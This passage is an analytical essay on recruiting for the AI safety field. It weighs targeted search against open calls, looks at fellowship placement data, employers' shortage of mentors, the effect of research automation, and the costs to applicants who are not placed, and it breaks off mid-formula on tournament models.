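Ngo can accept the standard advice's view of how unequal people are and still reject its view of whether the best ones can be identified in advance. Believing that success comes from skill rather than luck is a reason to choose people carefully. But the skill could be invisible until someone has done the work, so Ngo needs a further reason to search narrowly.

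His reason is that people who need a softened message, or need to see respected people involved first, seldom think clearly about AI risk. One commenter spelled out the implication that the very best people will come across the field's writing by themselves. Another said that none of the later arrivals they most respected had needed persuading. If they are right, *c* is close to zero for exceptional people who come through ordinary recruitment, and the search argument fails even if programmes choose well.

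A narrow search also depends on recognising the best people before they have been tried. Ngo has written elsewhere that funders find it hard to tell who will do good research, or even which past research was good. If experts can't agree on past research, they will also disagree about whom to invite. A field can't rely on one person's conversations for its recruitment, though Ngo may trust his own judgement more than a funder's, and a researcher does learn more from talking to someone at length than from reading a grant application.

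The choice between an open call and targeted search depends on how many exceptional people each would attract who would not join anyway, and how many of them the programme would recognise. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 exceptional people could do the work, and 10 of them have records that make them easy to spot. Of those 10, 7 would join anyway, as would 3 of the 10 who are hard to spot. Personal invitations that persuade half of the remaining 3 easy-to-spot people would add 1.5 researchers. An open call that attracts half of the remaining 7 hard-to-spot people would bring in 3.5 applicants, but a programme with a selection validity of 0.5 would recognise only about 40% of them, adding 1.4 researchers.

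Invitations are the better choice in that case, since they take a few conversations rather than thousands of applications. But if 15 of the 20 people were hidden, invitations would add 0.75 researchers and the open call 2.1. The case for wide recruitment therefore depends on most exceptional people being hard to spot, and on many of them not entering the field on their own.

### Replies to Ngo

One reply accepted that a few people do most of the important thinking but rejected the conclusion. It argued that trying to predict who will use ideas takes much more effort than spreading them. Filtering is also error-prone, so some very good people will never hear the arguments unless the arguments circulate widely. Very able people who lack confidence may also start to doubt their own better view after meeting others who have misunderstood the problem.

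This is a good argument for publishing but a weaker one for attracting more applicants to full-time programmes, which cost far more per person than an essay. The same commenter hosted about eight retreats for some 60 people in 2022 and 2023, and got a reasonable sense of how well at least half of them understood the main ideas of alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Only two met the commenter's standard. Exceptional people may be rare and hard to find, or the field may have taught most of the others badly.

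Another commenter doubted that people who joined early did so through better judgement. About a dozen people who attended the commenter's university college between 2017 and 2020 now work full time on AI safety, far more than from the university's other colleges. The colleges presumably admit similar students, so the difference suggests that friends drew each other in. This is a single anecdote, which the commenter noticed because it was striking, but it fits Brewer's and Wu's accounts. If joining depends that much on who a student's friends are, there must be equally able students at the other colleges who never joined.

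Able people can also hear the arguments early and still not enter the field. A third commenter read a novel in 1994 that made them worry about an AI takeover, assumed that plenty of smarter people would deal with it, and went into cryptography. An invitation, or knowing how few people were working on the problem, might have changed that decision.

Ngo's own history also counts against his view. He says that he needed a lot of social proof before he joined the field, and that he was then lucky enough to meet and learn from outstanding people. A recruiter who followed his current policy might have passed over the younger Ngo, though he doubts that his path can be repeated often.

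Ngo also observes that the field's best thinkers are still disproportionately those who joined first. In the same discussion, he named 11 founders and said that his most insightful conversations are surprisingly often with people from the beginning. But the first arrivals had first choice of problems and have had longer to build a reputation, and Ngo suggests that founders of any field may look brilliant because later work takes place on their terms. Hobbhahn, whose organisation grew out of an open programme, is one of the few newcomers Ngo said he respects.

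### Whether a crowd drives the best people away

The choice would be easier if programmes could recruit widely and filter later without harm. Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that they can, because fellowships and grantmakers can keep their standards high even if outreach attracts many weak candidates. MATS admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025.

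Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that the people a programme wants to filter out will resist it. He argued that they have come to see themselves as part of the field and think they deserve its money, so they game admissions tests and then almost every other signal of talent, including those that other programmes use. Kidd answered that he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower MATS's standards.

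The two are partly discussing different things, because applicants can game a test without asking anyone to make it easier. Another commenter pointed out that investment banks and trading firms also attract crowds of ambitious applicants and seem to cope. But these firms find out fairly quickly whether a recruit makes money, while a safety organisation may never find out whether its research reduced risk.

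Recruiting widely can also change who wants to join. One objection to Kidd was that people need able peers to develop, so a local group full of weak or uninterested members may hold back its best ones before they apply to a fellowship. 80,000 Hours notes that the most capable people may be easier to put off, because they have high standards and good alternatives, but thinks that few people give up on AI safety after one bad impression. Its evidence for this is limited because, as it acknowledges, people who never get involved are hard to survey.

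Even a small effect, if it exists, would matter to the search argument. Suppose a wider campaign brings in five extra exceptional people, but the larger and less selective community puts off 10% of the 22 who would have come anyway. The net gain falls from five to 2.8. A similar loss of ordinary entrants would be easier to replace.

### MATS and Redwood Research

Buck Shlegeris, the head of the AI safety lab Redwood Research, has described MATS and Redwood as two philosophies for getting more technical safety research done. In October 2021, Redwood had ten staff and planned to grow into a lab that would do a lot of alignment research itself. MATS began soon afterwards as a part-time project by Stanford students, and brought in newcomers to work with mentors from many organisations.

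In a conversation that Bergal published with her essay, Shlegeris said it was very unclear which approach had done better, but that MATS looked "at the very least competitive" and had helped produce a huge amount of research that he was glad existed. He thought that any rule of thumb that would have led people not to work on MATS in its early days had turned out badly. His favourable view of MATS is some evidence for its approach, because he runs the other organisation and had reason to prefer that one's.

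*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with Kidd on The Cognitive Revolution, reported that MATS had 446 alumni, working at nearly every AI safety organisation. The host has donated to MATS and discloses that MATS sponsors the podcast. Alumni have spread widely through the field, but some of them would have worked in it without MATS.

Shlegeris was judging the total amount of useful research, which is what the multiplier argument predicts. He didn't say that MATS had found exceptional people whom Redwood would have missed. MATS admitted one applicant in three in its early days, so its early success didn't come from sifting an enormous pool. It may owe more to the programme's mentors, or to people who already cared about AI safety and had been waiting for somewhere to do the work. The same approach might add less now that 2,203 people apply for 120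 places.

The two organisations also depend on each other. Adam Kaufman met Shlegeris at a retreat for student groups, applied to MATS, did his fellowship at Redwood and now works there. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker, helped teach a machine-learning course at Redwood before becoming an intern. Redwood had its own ways of trying people out, so in practice the two differed partly in scale.

### Talent that a narrow search misses

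Outside AI safety, researchers can measure how often talented people fail to enter a field. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median incomes. Much of the gap remained among children with equal scores on early mathematics tests.

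Contact with inventors explained part of the difference. Children whose families moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, and children tended to invent in the same kinds of technology as the people around them. Girls were more likely to invent in a given technology if local women worked in it, but local men working in it made no such difference. General differences between schools can't easily explain a pattern this specific. Bell and colleagues call the people who never had such contact "lost Einsteins".

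Bell and colleagues' most relevant finding for Ngo's view is that women and people from poor families were just as scarce among inventors of highly cited patents as among inventors in general. If obstacles stopped only mediocre inventors, these groups would be less scarce among the highly cited. So in invention, at least, exceptional people don't reliably find their own way in.

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose ability was already on record. Olympiad scores predict later success, but among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries published about a third fewer papers than those from rich countries and received less than half as many citations.

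These results support looking in more places, but they don't all support an open call. The olympiad publishes its contestants' names and scores, so a recruiter could write to every medallist from a poorer country without advertising to anyone else. Those medallists probably lacked money, a strong university department or a visa, so a funded place would help them more than an announcement.

The lost inventors are harder to reach because their paths diverged from those of other inventors in childhood. By the time a fellowship advertises, many will not have studied the mathematics or computing it requires. An open call also mostly reaches people who already follow the field, so a programme can attract thousands of applicants and still draw them from the same few universities. If the reason for recruiting widely is to find hidden talent, another thousand applicants from places with no AI safety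 group are likely to be worth more than another thousand from Harvard or Cambridge. This assumes that applicants from those places have had the chance to learn the basics and that programmes can recognise ability in an unfamiliar CV.

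## Whether the field can use the people it finds

An exceptional researcher who does well in a fellowship still needs a job, computing power and, at first, a supervisor. In the formula for the search argument, *u* is the chance that the field puts the person to good use. Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle in 2026. *Founding and Field-Building*, MATS's page for a new fellowship track, reports that funding is growing faster than the field's capacity to spend it, and that organisations increasingly lack people who can manage and expand them.

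### Why employers hire so few juniors

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Their main complaint was a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so an organisation with plenty of money may still not be able to grow. Many organisations therefore hire only people who need very little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda.

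A bad hire also does more harm when supervision is scarce, so employers want strong evidence about a candidate. They trust their own experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know, more than credentials, interviews or publications. Fellowships help employers because a mentor who has watched someone for three months can vouch for them. But a very able person may struggle to get hired if nobody in the field has worked with them.

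Teichman describes the study as a synthesis of impressions, and few of the interviews were about governance. MATS trains juniors, so it has an interest in the finding that fellowships are crucial to hiring. But the finding that employers can't absorb many juniors is more believable because it goes against that interest.

*New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on 25 interviews in 2026, suggests that employers' caution is part of the problem too. It reports that employers get hundreds of applications for a single role (670 in one case), yet leave positions empty for months. One manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified to advance. Some employers openly say they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. They have some reason to be cautious, since one organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.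 Most of the interviewees were experienced professionals trying to enter the field, so the account leans towards their view.

Some of the scarcest people are not researchers. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, lists chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Several of the leaders surveyed thought one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course or fellowship could be enough for roles outside technical research. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek adds that research managers are particularly hard to find, and that a great research manager needn't be a great researcher. A programme that admits only the most promising researchers may therefore turn away people who could ease the shortage of supervision.

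### More fellows for the same mentors

Mentors on MATS's founding track offer from 45 minutes every two weeks to an hour or more every week, with extra calls and messages when needed. Over ten weeks, most fellows get about 4 to 10 hours of scheduled conversation. If a programme admits more fellows without finding more mentors, each fellow gets less of this time, and mentors learn less about each one.

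The table shows how this affects hiring in a simple model. Each of 100 mentors has ten hours, and employers later hire the 20 fellows with the best reports. The mentors' errors average out as they spend more time with a fellow, and the extra fellows are as able as the others.

| Fellows | Mentor hours per fellow | Validity of mentors' judgement | Average ability of the 20 hired (standard deviations above the average fellow) |
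|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.72 |

With four times as many fellows, employers have more people to choose from but end up with weaker ones, because they know less about each. If ten hours gave a validity of 0.8 instead, doubling the number of fellows would raise the average from 1.11 to 1.20, and doubling it again would lower it to 1.14. In practice, the extra fellows would come from further down the list of applicants, so the results would be worse than these.

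Some of Teichman's interviewees proposed four-week trials designed purely for hiring. They thought these could screen four to five times as many people, though they would produce less research. Replacing a twelve-week fellowship with four-week trials would only triple the number of people screened. The rest of the increase would have to come from supervising more people at once, unless the interviewees were comparing the trials with a longer programme.

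Other interviewees wanted more time, and said that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. A programme could satisfy both groups by giving many people a short trial and a few of them a long one. A month may well be enough to show whether someone can work in a particular team, but probably not whether they can choose good research problems for years. Short trials would therefore help employers who need competent staff more than they would help the search for exceptional researchers. The interviews do not measure how accurate a four-week trial would be.

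An easier improvement would be for mentors to give every departing fellow a structured evaluation of qualities such as research judgement, speed and independence. This would spread information that mentors already have. The autumn fellowship that MATS added in 2026 lasted ten weeks, two fewer than the summer one. Unless the number of mentors also rises, running three fellowships a year will require each mentor to supervise for more of the year.

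### What fellows do afterwards

The most quoted figure comes from MATS, which stated in 2025 that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety or security. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports a similar figure, based on 647 profiles of participants across nine fellowships. Older figures come from a 2024 alumni survey, summarised in a post by Richards, and from a MATS follow-up of fellows who stayed for an extension in spring 2024. Anthropic publishes a hiring figure for its own four-month fellowship.

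| Source | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Richards | 72 alumni of MATS's first four programmes | 49% working or interning on alignment or control, 29% researching independently |
| MATS, extension | Cohort of 36 | 61% working full time on AI safety within five months |
| MATS, 2025 | Alumni from before 2025 | 80% working on AI safety or security |
| Clay | 647 profiles from nine fellowships | About 80% working in AI safety |
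| Anthropic | Past cohorts of a programme with over 200 fellows since early 2025 | Over 35% joined Anthropic full time to work on safety |

People counted as "working on AI safety" don't always have a lasting paid job. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, but more than a third of these people were researching independently, perhaps on a short grant or on savings. The rest, 49% of respondents, included interns. Only 46% of alumni answered, so the true share of alumni doing alignment work could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were, to 90%, if all of them were.

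Clay's 80% is even rougher. The profiles include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and some were still fellows at the time. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, judged by eye who worked in AI safety, and warns that the result is only a rough guide. Żurek also doubts the figure and expects short or remote programmes to do worse.

A firmer result from the same data is that 11% of the alumni went on to another fellowship. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge. One commenter saw nothing wrong with this, since some people need six months to change careers and others need three. Some alumni could also have taken a second fellowship because they couldn't find a job after the first. The profiles don't show which explanation is right.

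MATS's alumni survey of late 2025 is less useful than its size suggests because, as MATS (2026) warns, its 123 respondents chose to take part and were mostly engaged, successful alumni. The published figures also look wrong. The breakdown by cohort, which covers 106 people, implies that 95% worked at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI). In one cohort the shares were 94% and 100%. The categories could overlap, but the accompanying summary gives the share at safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more.

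The survey's answers about how MATS had helped are easier to interpret. Respondents most often mentioned better research skills (32 times), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). CVs, connections and references were together mentioned more than twice as often as skills, which fits what employers told Teichman about whom they trust. If a fellowship mainly makes people easier to hire, some of its fellows may be getting jobs that would otherwise have gone to equally able people who didn't get in.

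Anthropic's figure is the clearest evidence that a fellowship can lead to a job, because it counts actual hires. It understates how many fellows went into safety work, since others found it elsewhere. But Anthropic is one of the richest employers in the field and chose the fellows itself, so its figure is a poor guide to what happens after a typical fellowship.

### Fellows who work on making AI more capable

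In the 2024 survey, 1.4% of alumni, or one person in 72, said they worked on AI capabilities, although MATS also describes the work of three alumni who chose that answer. Clay estimates that 4.5% of the people in the larger dataset, about 30, work at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Some of them may do policy or other work that doesn't make AI more capable.

In 2023 MATS judged that one more typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten typical capabilities researchers, because much capabilities work achieves little and safety has more easy problems left. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, the commenter who reported eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities now put the figure closer to 100. On either estimate, losing a few typical fellows to capabilities work hardly matters, but losing an exceptional person could. Another commenter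 argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded loosely as a result of early recruitment around AI risk, which could make the whole effort harmful so far. Bergal replied that recruitment should then also get credit for the wider movement concerned with AI risk, and that the labs would probably have appeared before long anyway.

### How many jobs are open to newcomers

On 17 June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations. Only 6%, about four roles, were clearly open to people early in their careers. These had a word such as "junior", "intern" or "fellow" in the title, or asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles. Eleven roles stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median was four.

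The true share of roles open to newcomers could be well above 6%, because most of the other titles gave no clue about seniority. It could also be lower if senior vacancies often go unadvertised, as the snapshot's compilers believe. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) supports that belief, but it also found relatively few advertisements for either senior or entry-level people on its own job board. The snapshot's strong tilt towards senior roles may therefore be recent, or may reflect which organisations it covers. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026) shows that Goodfire alone had 24 of the 69 roles, and that Redwood Research and GovAI were missing.

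A placement rate near 80% and an entry-level share of 6% can both be roughly right. Many fellows already have research experience, and they leave with references that other newcomers lack. The placement figures also mostly come from years when there were far fewer fellows. MATS took four years to train its 446 alumni, while Żurek estimates that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026.

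The field would have to grow unusually fast to employ all the 2026 graduates. Figures from 80,000 Hours imply that the number of full-time workers grew by an average of 54% a year between 2017 and 2025. At that rate, a field of 1,000 to 2,000 people would add about 540 to 1,100 jobs in a year, enough for between a fifth and a half of the graduates if nobody else were hired. Employing 80% of them would take 1,600 to 2,000 jobs. Some graduates will go back to university, and people leaving the field will open up other jobs, but the older placement rates are probably too optimistic for such a large group.

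A shortage of jobs should hurt exceptional fellows less than the rest. If employers hired a third of all graduates and judged them with a validity of 0.5, someone in the top 1% would have about an 85% chance of being hired. If employers hired only a tenth, the chance would fall to about 50%. So a shortage weakens the multiplier argument more than the search argument.

### MATS's 2023 reply, checked against later evidence

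MATS answered the criticism that it trained more people than there were jobs by saying that alumni had already started Apollo Research, Leap Labs and a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which could hire others. It also expected new organisations and funders to enter the field. MATS would still count alumni who returned to academia or industry as successes if they did more relevant research or gained skills that could get them hired later.

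The prediction about new organisations has held up well. MATS reported in 2025 that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni had co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that were still active. Apollo alone advertised 12 of the roles in the June 2026 snapshot.

It is harder to tell whether founders create enough jobs. If 80 of 100 alumni work on safety and 10 of those 80 are founders, with two founders per organisation, there would be five organisations. Each would need 14 employees to provide as many jobs as the other 70 alumni hold. A successful organisation can easily grow that large, but many start-ups stay smaller. New organisations also need experienced staff, so at first they compete for the senior people whose scarcity keeps juniors out.

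MATS was also right about funders, and the shortage has since shifted from money to management. MATS is trying to fix this with a new founding track that trains people to start and run organisations. If it works, the same mentors and grants would support more research jobs, and the field could take on more fellows. The track only began in autumn 2026, so there are no results yet.

Hardly anyone has checked the claim about skills. None of the surveys follows people who left the field to see whether they came back or used what they had learned. One respondent in 2024 was a postdoctoral researcher who worked on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time, and it isn't clear whether MATS would call that a success. A standard that includes anyone who has gained useful skills is very hard to fail. A better test would be how many of the people who leave return to paid safety work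 within, say, three years. The value of those skills may also be falling as AI takes over more of the work that junior researchers do.

### What automated research does to the argument

Teichman's interviewees at frontier AI companies said their work had already changed a great deal. AI agents could write whole features. Senior engineers got more out of the agents because they noticed when the code was badly designed, whereas junior engineers often accepted poor code that someone later had to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and to place more value on judgement and "research taste", the ability to pick promising problems.

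At the time, most technical organisations still wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda. A majority expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years. MATS has not checked how well its similar 2024 report predicted hiring, though Teichman thinks the report's broad categories have lasted.

Later research supports the employers' view of execution. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known problems in a language model, such as deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them against public benchmarks. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with the humans' ideas didn't improve the results.

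These tasks suited automation because the agents could use a benchmark to check whether they had succeeded. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects experiments of this sort to be the easiest alignment research to automate. Conceptual work, such as deciding what an aligned system should do and how to measure it, requires more judgement. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual work, so some of the hardest work had been done before the agents started.

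Automation may also speed up research much less than it speeds up coding. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that faster coding adds little when other work is the bottleneck. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double their output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his analysis.

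If AI does the routine experiments, an average junior researcher adds less, and there is less reason to recruit people in bulk. But an exceptional one may add more, because someone who chooses problems well can direct many agents at once. That would make researchers' contributions more unequal and a successful search more valuable.

However, such people would also become harder to find through a fellowship. A mentor who sees a good set of experiments may not know how much of the work the agent did. Programmes would have to test judgement more directly, and Teichman's interviewees called research taste perhaps the hardest skill to develop.

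Employers can also look for people who have already shown good judgement in another field. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) invited professors, technical founders and senior engineers to apply for a residency of six weeks to six months that required no background in machine learning. It explained that framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing increasingly matter most in AI research. The pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so Anthropic evidently values such people highly. The more the field needs proven judgement, the more it can rely on targeted search among people with long track records, and the less it needs thousands of applications from beginners.

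### Whether newcomers can still catch up

Readers of Bergal's 2026 essay disagreed about how much time beginners have left. One commenter guessed that about half of the people who start serious work on AI safety in the next year will never reach "intelligence escape velocity", because AI will improve at research faster than they can learn and they will always lag behind. The commenter expected AI to surpass top human experts in 2028, and would already put less effort into the early stages of the pipeline.

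A reply objected that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that most of it comes from helping others understand the situation or building tools that could help governments and companies coordinate. It also argued that the most capable newcomers already use AI to learn faster and don't need five years of research experience to be useful.

The first commenter accepted that the worry applies much less to policy and communications. But newcomers who can't contribute to research are less useful to mentors and collaborators, and so may get fewer chances to advance. The commenter also expected that people without some minimum understanding of AI safety would soon have nothing to add even as managers of AI agents, because another agent could manage them.

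There is some evidence that newcomers can contribute quickly. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship, and Chen and colleagues did their study of automated researchers in that programme. Bergal has often seen people, including some university students, start useful work within a year of getting involved. These people were selected, and Anthropic's fellows also had a lot of computing power and close mentoring, so the examples show what good candidates can do with good support.

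### How a short horizon reduces the payoff

A search for exceptional researchers requires most of its money and effort at the start, but its benefits come over the rest of the researchers' careers. If AI systems take over their work after a few years, most of those benefits disappear.

Suppose an exceptional researcher produces as much as five average ones, which is within the range of three to eight that evidence from science suggests. The table shows how their total output, in years of an average researcher's work, depends on how soon they become useful and how much longer human researchers are needed.

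| Years until AI takes over the work | Useful after six months | Useful after one year | Useful after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 147.5 | 145 | 135 |
| 10 | 47.5 | 45 | 35 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5 | 0 |

If finding this person takes the equivalent of ten years of an average researcher's work, counting the time of mentors, staff and other candidates, the search returns many times that much work over a 30-year horizon. If the person needs a year to become useful, the search only breaks even over a three-year horizon. Over a two-year horizon, it takes more work than it returns, even if they need just six months.

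Work done shortly before AI takes over could be more valuable than work done at other times. If each year of it were worth three times as much, someone who became useful after one year would be worth 30 units with a three-year horizon, instead of 10. But the time that mentors spend on the search would also be worth three times as much, so the case for the search would be stronger only if it mostly used the time of people who couldn't yet do valuable work themselves.

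Bergal thinks that most recruitment still looks very good even if little time remains, though she accepts the case is weaker for high-school students. This is plausible for people who are nearly ready to contribute, and for policy work that may continue after AI has automated research, but less so for a beginner who needs several years of training. Senior researchers who expect little time to remain also have good reason to spend it on their own work, or on colleagues who need little help, as many of the employers in Teichman's interviews already prefer to do.

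## What recruitment costs the entrants who are not placed

Much of the loss from a wide search falls on people who try to join the field and don't find a place in it. This loss is part of *L* in the formula for the search argument. Rejected applicants mainly lose time, while unplaced fellows give up more but also get more in return.

| | Rejected applicants | Unplaced fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours on each application, and sometimes months of preparation | The same, plus the fellowship and the job search after it |
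| Pay | Nothing for a single application, but a lot for anyone who leaves a job to prepare | The gap between the stipend and a normal salary, then perhaps months without income |
| Career | Delay, if they put off other plans | Delay, and experience that other employers may not value |
| Morale | Repeated rejection, often without reasons | Rejection after getting close, sometimes after moving country |
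| Gains | Practice, and occasionally feedback | Stipend, training, contacts and a mentor's reference |

A well-funded fellowship costs most people little while it lasts. MATS (2026) offered summer fellows $15,000 for twelve weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. Someone who left a $100,000 job would give up about $23,000 in salary and come fairly close to breaking even. The larger loss comes afterwards, since six months of looking for work would cost the same person $50,000 in salary.

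About 75% of MATS fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. The extension gives mentors longer to judge them, but it can also keep a fellow on stipends for 15 months before they learn whether the field will employ them. Fellows in the latest programme rated it 9.4 out of 10 on average, which probably reflects their experience during the fellowship more than its effect on their careers.

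### The hours behind one round of applications

Nobody has measured how long people spend applying to MATS, but the admissions figures allow a rough estimate. MATS told summer 2026 applicants that most people finish the general form in one to two hours. Those who reached the last stage then applied to individual mentors' groups, and some also did work tests and interviews. One applicant to a different MATS round logged 13 hours on applications to mentors' groups, two on a coding test and three on a work test, a total of 18 hours in addition to the general form.

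If all 2,203 summer applicants spent two hours, and the 804 who reached the last stage spent 18 more, the total is

2,203 × 2 + 804 × 18 ≈ 19,000 hours,

or 150 hours for each of the 126 offers. This is more than ten years of full-time work. It is also nearly a third of the time that 126 fellows would spend in the programme at 40 hours a week.

The 18 hours are the weakest part of the estimate because they come from one applicant, who may not be typical. That applicant got offers from three of the seven programmes they tried, so they may have taken more care than most. Only 519 of the 804 people in the last stage got a work test or interview. On the other hand, MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* reports that the 1,059 people who applied to at least one mentor's group applied to about eight on average, though 219 tried only one or two and 82 tried more than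 20. The table shows how the estimate changes with the number of hours assumed.

| Time spent after the general form | Total hours | Hours per offer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours for each of 804 people | 8,400 | 67 |
| 10 hours for each of 804 people | 12,400 | 99 |
| One hour for each application to a mentor's group | 13,300 | 105 |
| 18 hours for each of 804 people | 18,900 | 150 |
| 18 hours for each of 1,059 people | 23,500 | 186 |
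| 30 hours for each of 804 people | 28,500 | 226 |

On the main estimate, people who didn't get an offer spent about 16,400 hours in total. The 678 who reached the last stage spent 13,600 of those hours, or about 20 each, while the 1,399 whom MATS turned down earlier spent 2,800, or about 2 each.

For someone with average odds, applying is worthwhile if a place is worth more to them than 150 hours of their time. A paid fellowship that can start a career probably is. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* has a calculator for this decision. A commenter in its discussion suggests that applicants adjust the hourly value of their time for the psychological effect of applying. A person who earns £50 an hour but enjoys applying might use £5, while an unemployed person who hates it might use £200. With a 3.5% chance of success, a 20-hour application is then worthwhile if the place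 is worth at least £2,900 to the first person, or £114,000 to the second.

Preparing could have taken far more time than applying. If one summer applicant in ten had spent three months preparing full time, that would add about 110,000 hours, almost six times the main estimate. No data exist on how many did. They would also have learned useful things in some of that time, which people seldom do when filling in a form.

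Some people apply more than once, and the time they spend adds up. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer applicants, or 26%, had applied to an earlier round. The applicant who kept the log spent about 61 hours on seven programmes.

### What entrants say about it

Several people publicly described their attempts to enter AI safety in 2025 and 2026. Their accounts show what can happen but not how often, since people with a strong story are more likely to write about it.

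One of them began moving into AI safety full time in March 2025 and prioritized applications for about seven months. They became discouraged and concluded that beginners had practically no chance of getting "entry-level" posts. They now advise others in that position who have savings to stop waiting for approval and offer free help to projects they think matter. Some readers replied that few people can afford this. One had seen people pressured to leave a job or a degree, and made to feel uncommitted if they refused, when leaving would have put their families in financial trouble. Another had worked unpaid for five years and used up most of their savings, and thought the sacrifice acceptable.

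Experienced professionals report similar strain. Of 18 people trying to enter the field who were interviewed in 2026, at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and seven no longer felt able to keep trying. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

Other accounts are much happier. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, an applicant from South Africa describes applying to every open fellowship and getting several rejections before MATS accepted them. They handed in their notice the following Monday, left the country and had an excellent fellowship. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by someone who got in with no machine-learning experience on their CV and urges others to apply even if they feel unqualified. Someone rejected early by several programmes could easily have been as able as either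 of them, but would have had less reason to write about it.

Thirty rejections in a row may be normal even in less competitive industries, as a commenter on *Rejected from all the EA jobs you applied for?* thinks, but how much they hurt depends on what else the applicant is doing. *A plea to the laid off from an ex-Googler* recommends adding a few AI safety applications to an ordinary job search. An applicant who does this loses little if rejected, while someone who leaves work to apply full time has the same odds and much more to lose.

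### Evidence from scientific careers

Research on postdocs (temporary research jobs after a doctorate) gives a better idea of what people lose when they try for a research career and fail. *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine* (Kahn and Ginther, 2017) followed 10,402 people who received biomedical doctorates in the United States between 1980 and 2010. About 80% started in a postdoc, and they spent an average of 4.5 of their first eight years in one. Most wanted a permanent academic research post. Ten years after their doctorates, 27% of those who had done a postdoc held a tenured or tenure-track research job, and the share was 21% among the most recent graduates.

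During the first four years, the median starting salary was $44,724 for people who began in a postdoc and $73,662 for those who went straight into other work. The gap narrowed later but lasted for more than a decade. In government and nonprofit jobs and in academic research off the tenure track, former postdocs earned 17% less over 15 years than people who had not done a postdoc. In industry, they earned 21% less, or about $240,000. These losses equaled 2.5 to 3.1 years' income.

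The comparison doesn't prove that postdocs caused the losses, but it's unlikely that the people who did them were simply weaker candidates, because they had slightly better academic records. *What's another year?* (Cheng, 2023) examined 135,599 careers across science and engineering and found that each year as a postdoc was associated with about $3,700 less in annual earnings. *Postdoctoral employment and future non-academic career prospects* also found losses in most subjects for people who later left research institutions.

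Diethorn and Marschke (2023), in *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties*, explain why the loss varies. Three quarters of postdocs mainly do basic research, but only 10% of former postdocs in industry do. Those in industry had trained for different work, and they earned about 16% less than colleagues who had skipped the postdoc. Former postdocs who stayed in academic research off the tenure track earned about 16% more when the study classified people by the job they held each year. Postdocs were also 21 percentage points more likely to get a tenure-track research job, so the postdoc did help those who succeeded.

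An AI safety fellowship is far shorter than a postdoc. If each month reduced later earnings by as much as a month of a postdoc does, a twelve-week fellowship would lower them by less than $900 a year and a 15-month stay by about $4,600 a year. The loss could be smaller for people who learn to train and test language models, since many companies want that skill. It could be larger for someone who spends a year on theoretical alignment research and then needs an ordinary job. A programme could reduce the risk by having every fellow also do some work that other employers will recognise.

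### Tournaments and overconfidence

Kahn and Ginther conclude that postdocs are less like an investment in skills than like a tournament, in which many people accept low pay for a chance at a few good posts. The standard model of such contests comes from Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. Two equally able workers compete, the one with the higher output wins a prize *W*₁, and the other gets *W*₂. Output is preparation, μ, plus luck. Each worker prepares until a little more effort costs as much as it adds to the expected prize:

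(*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0) = *C*′(μ).

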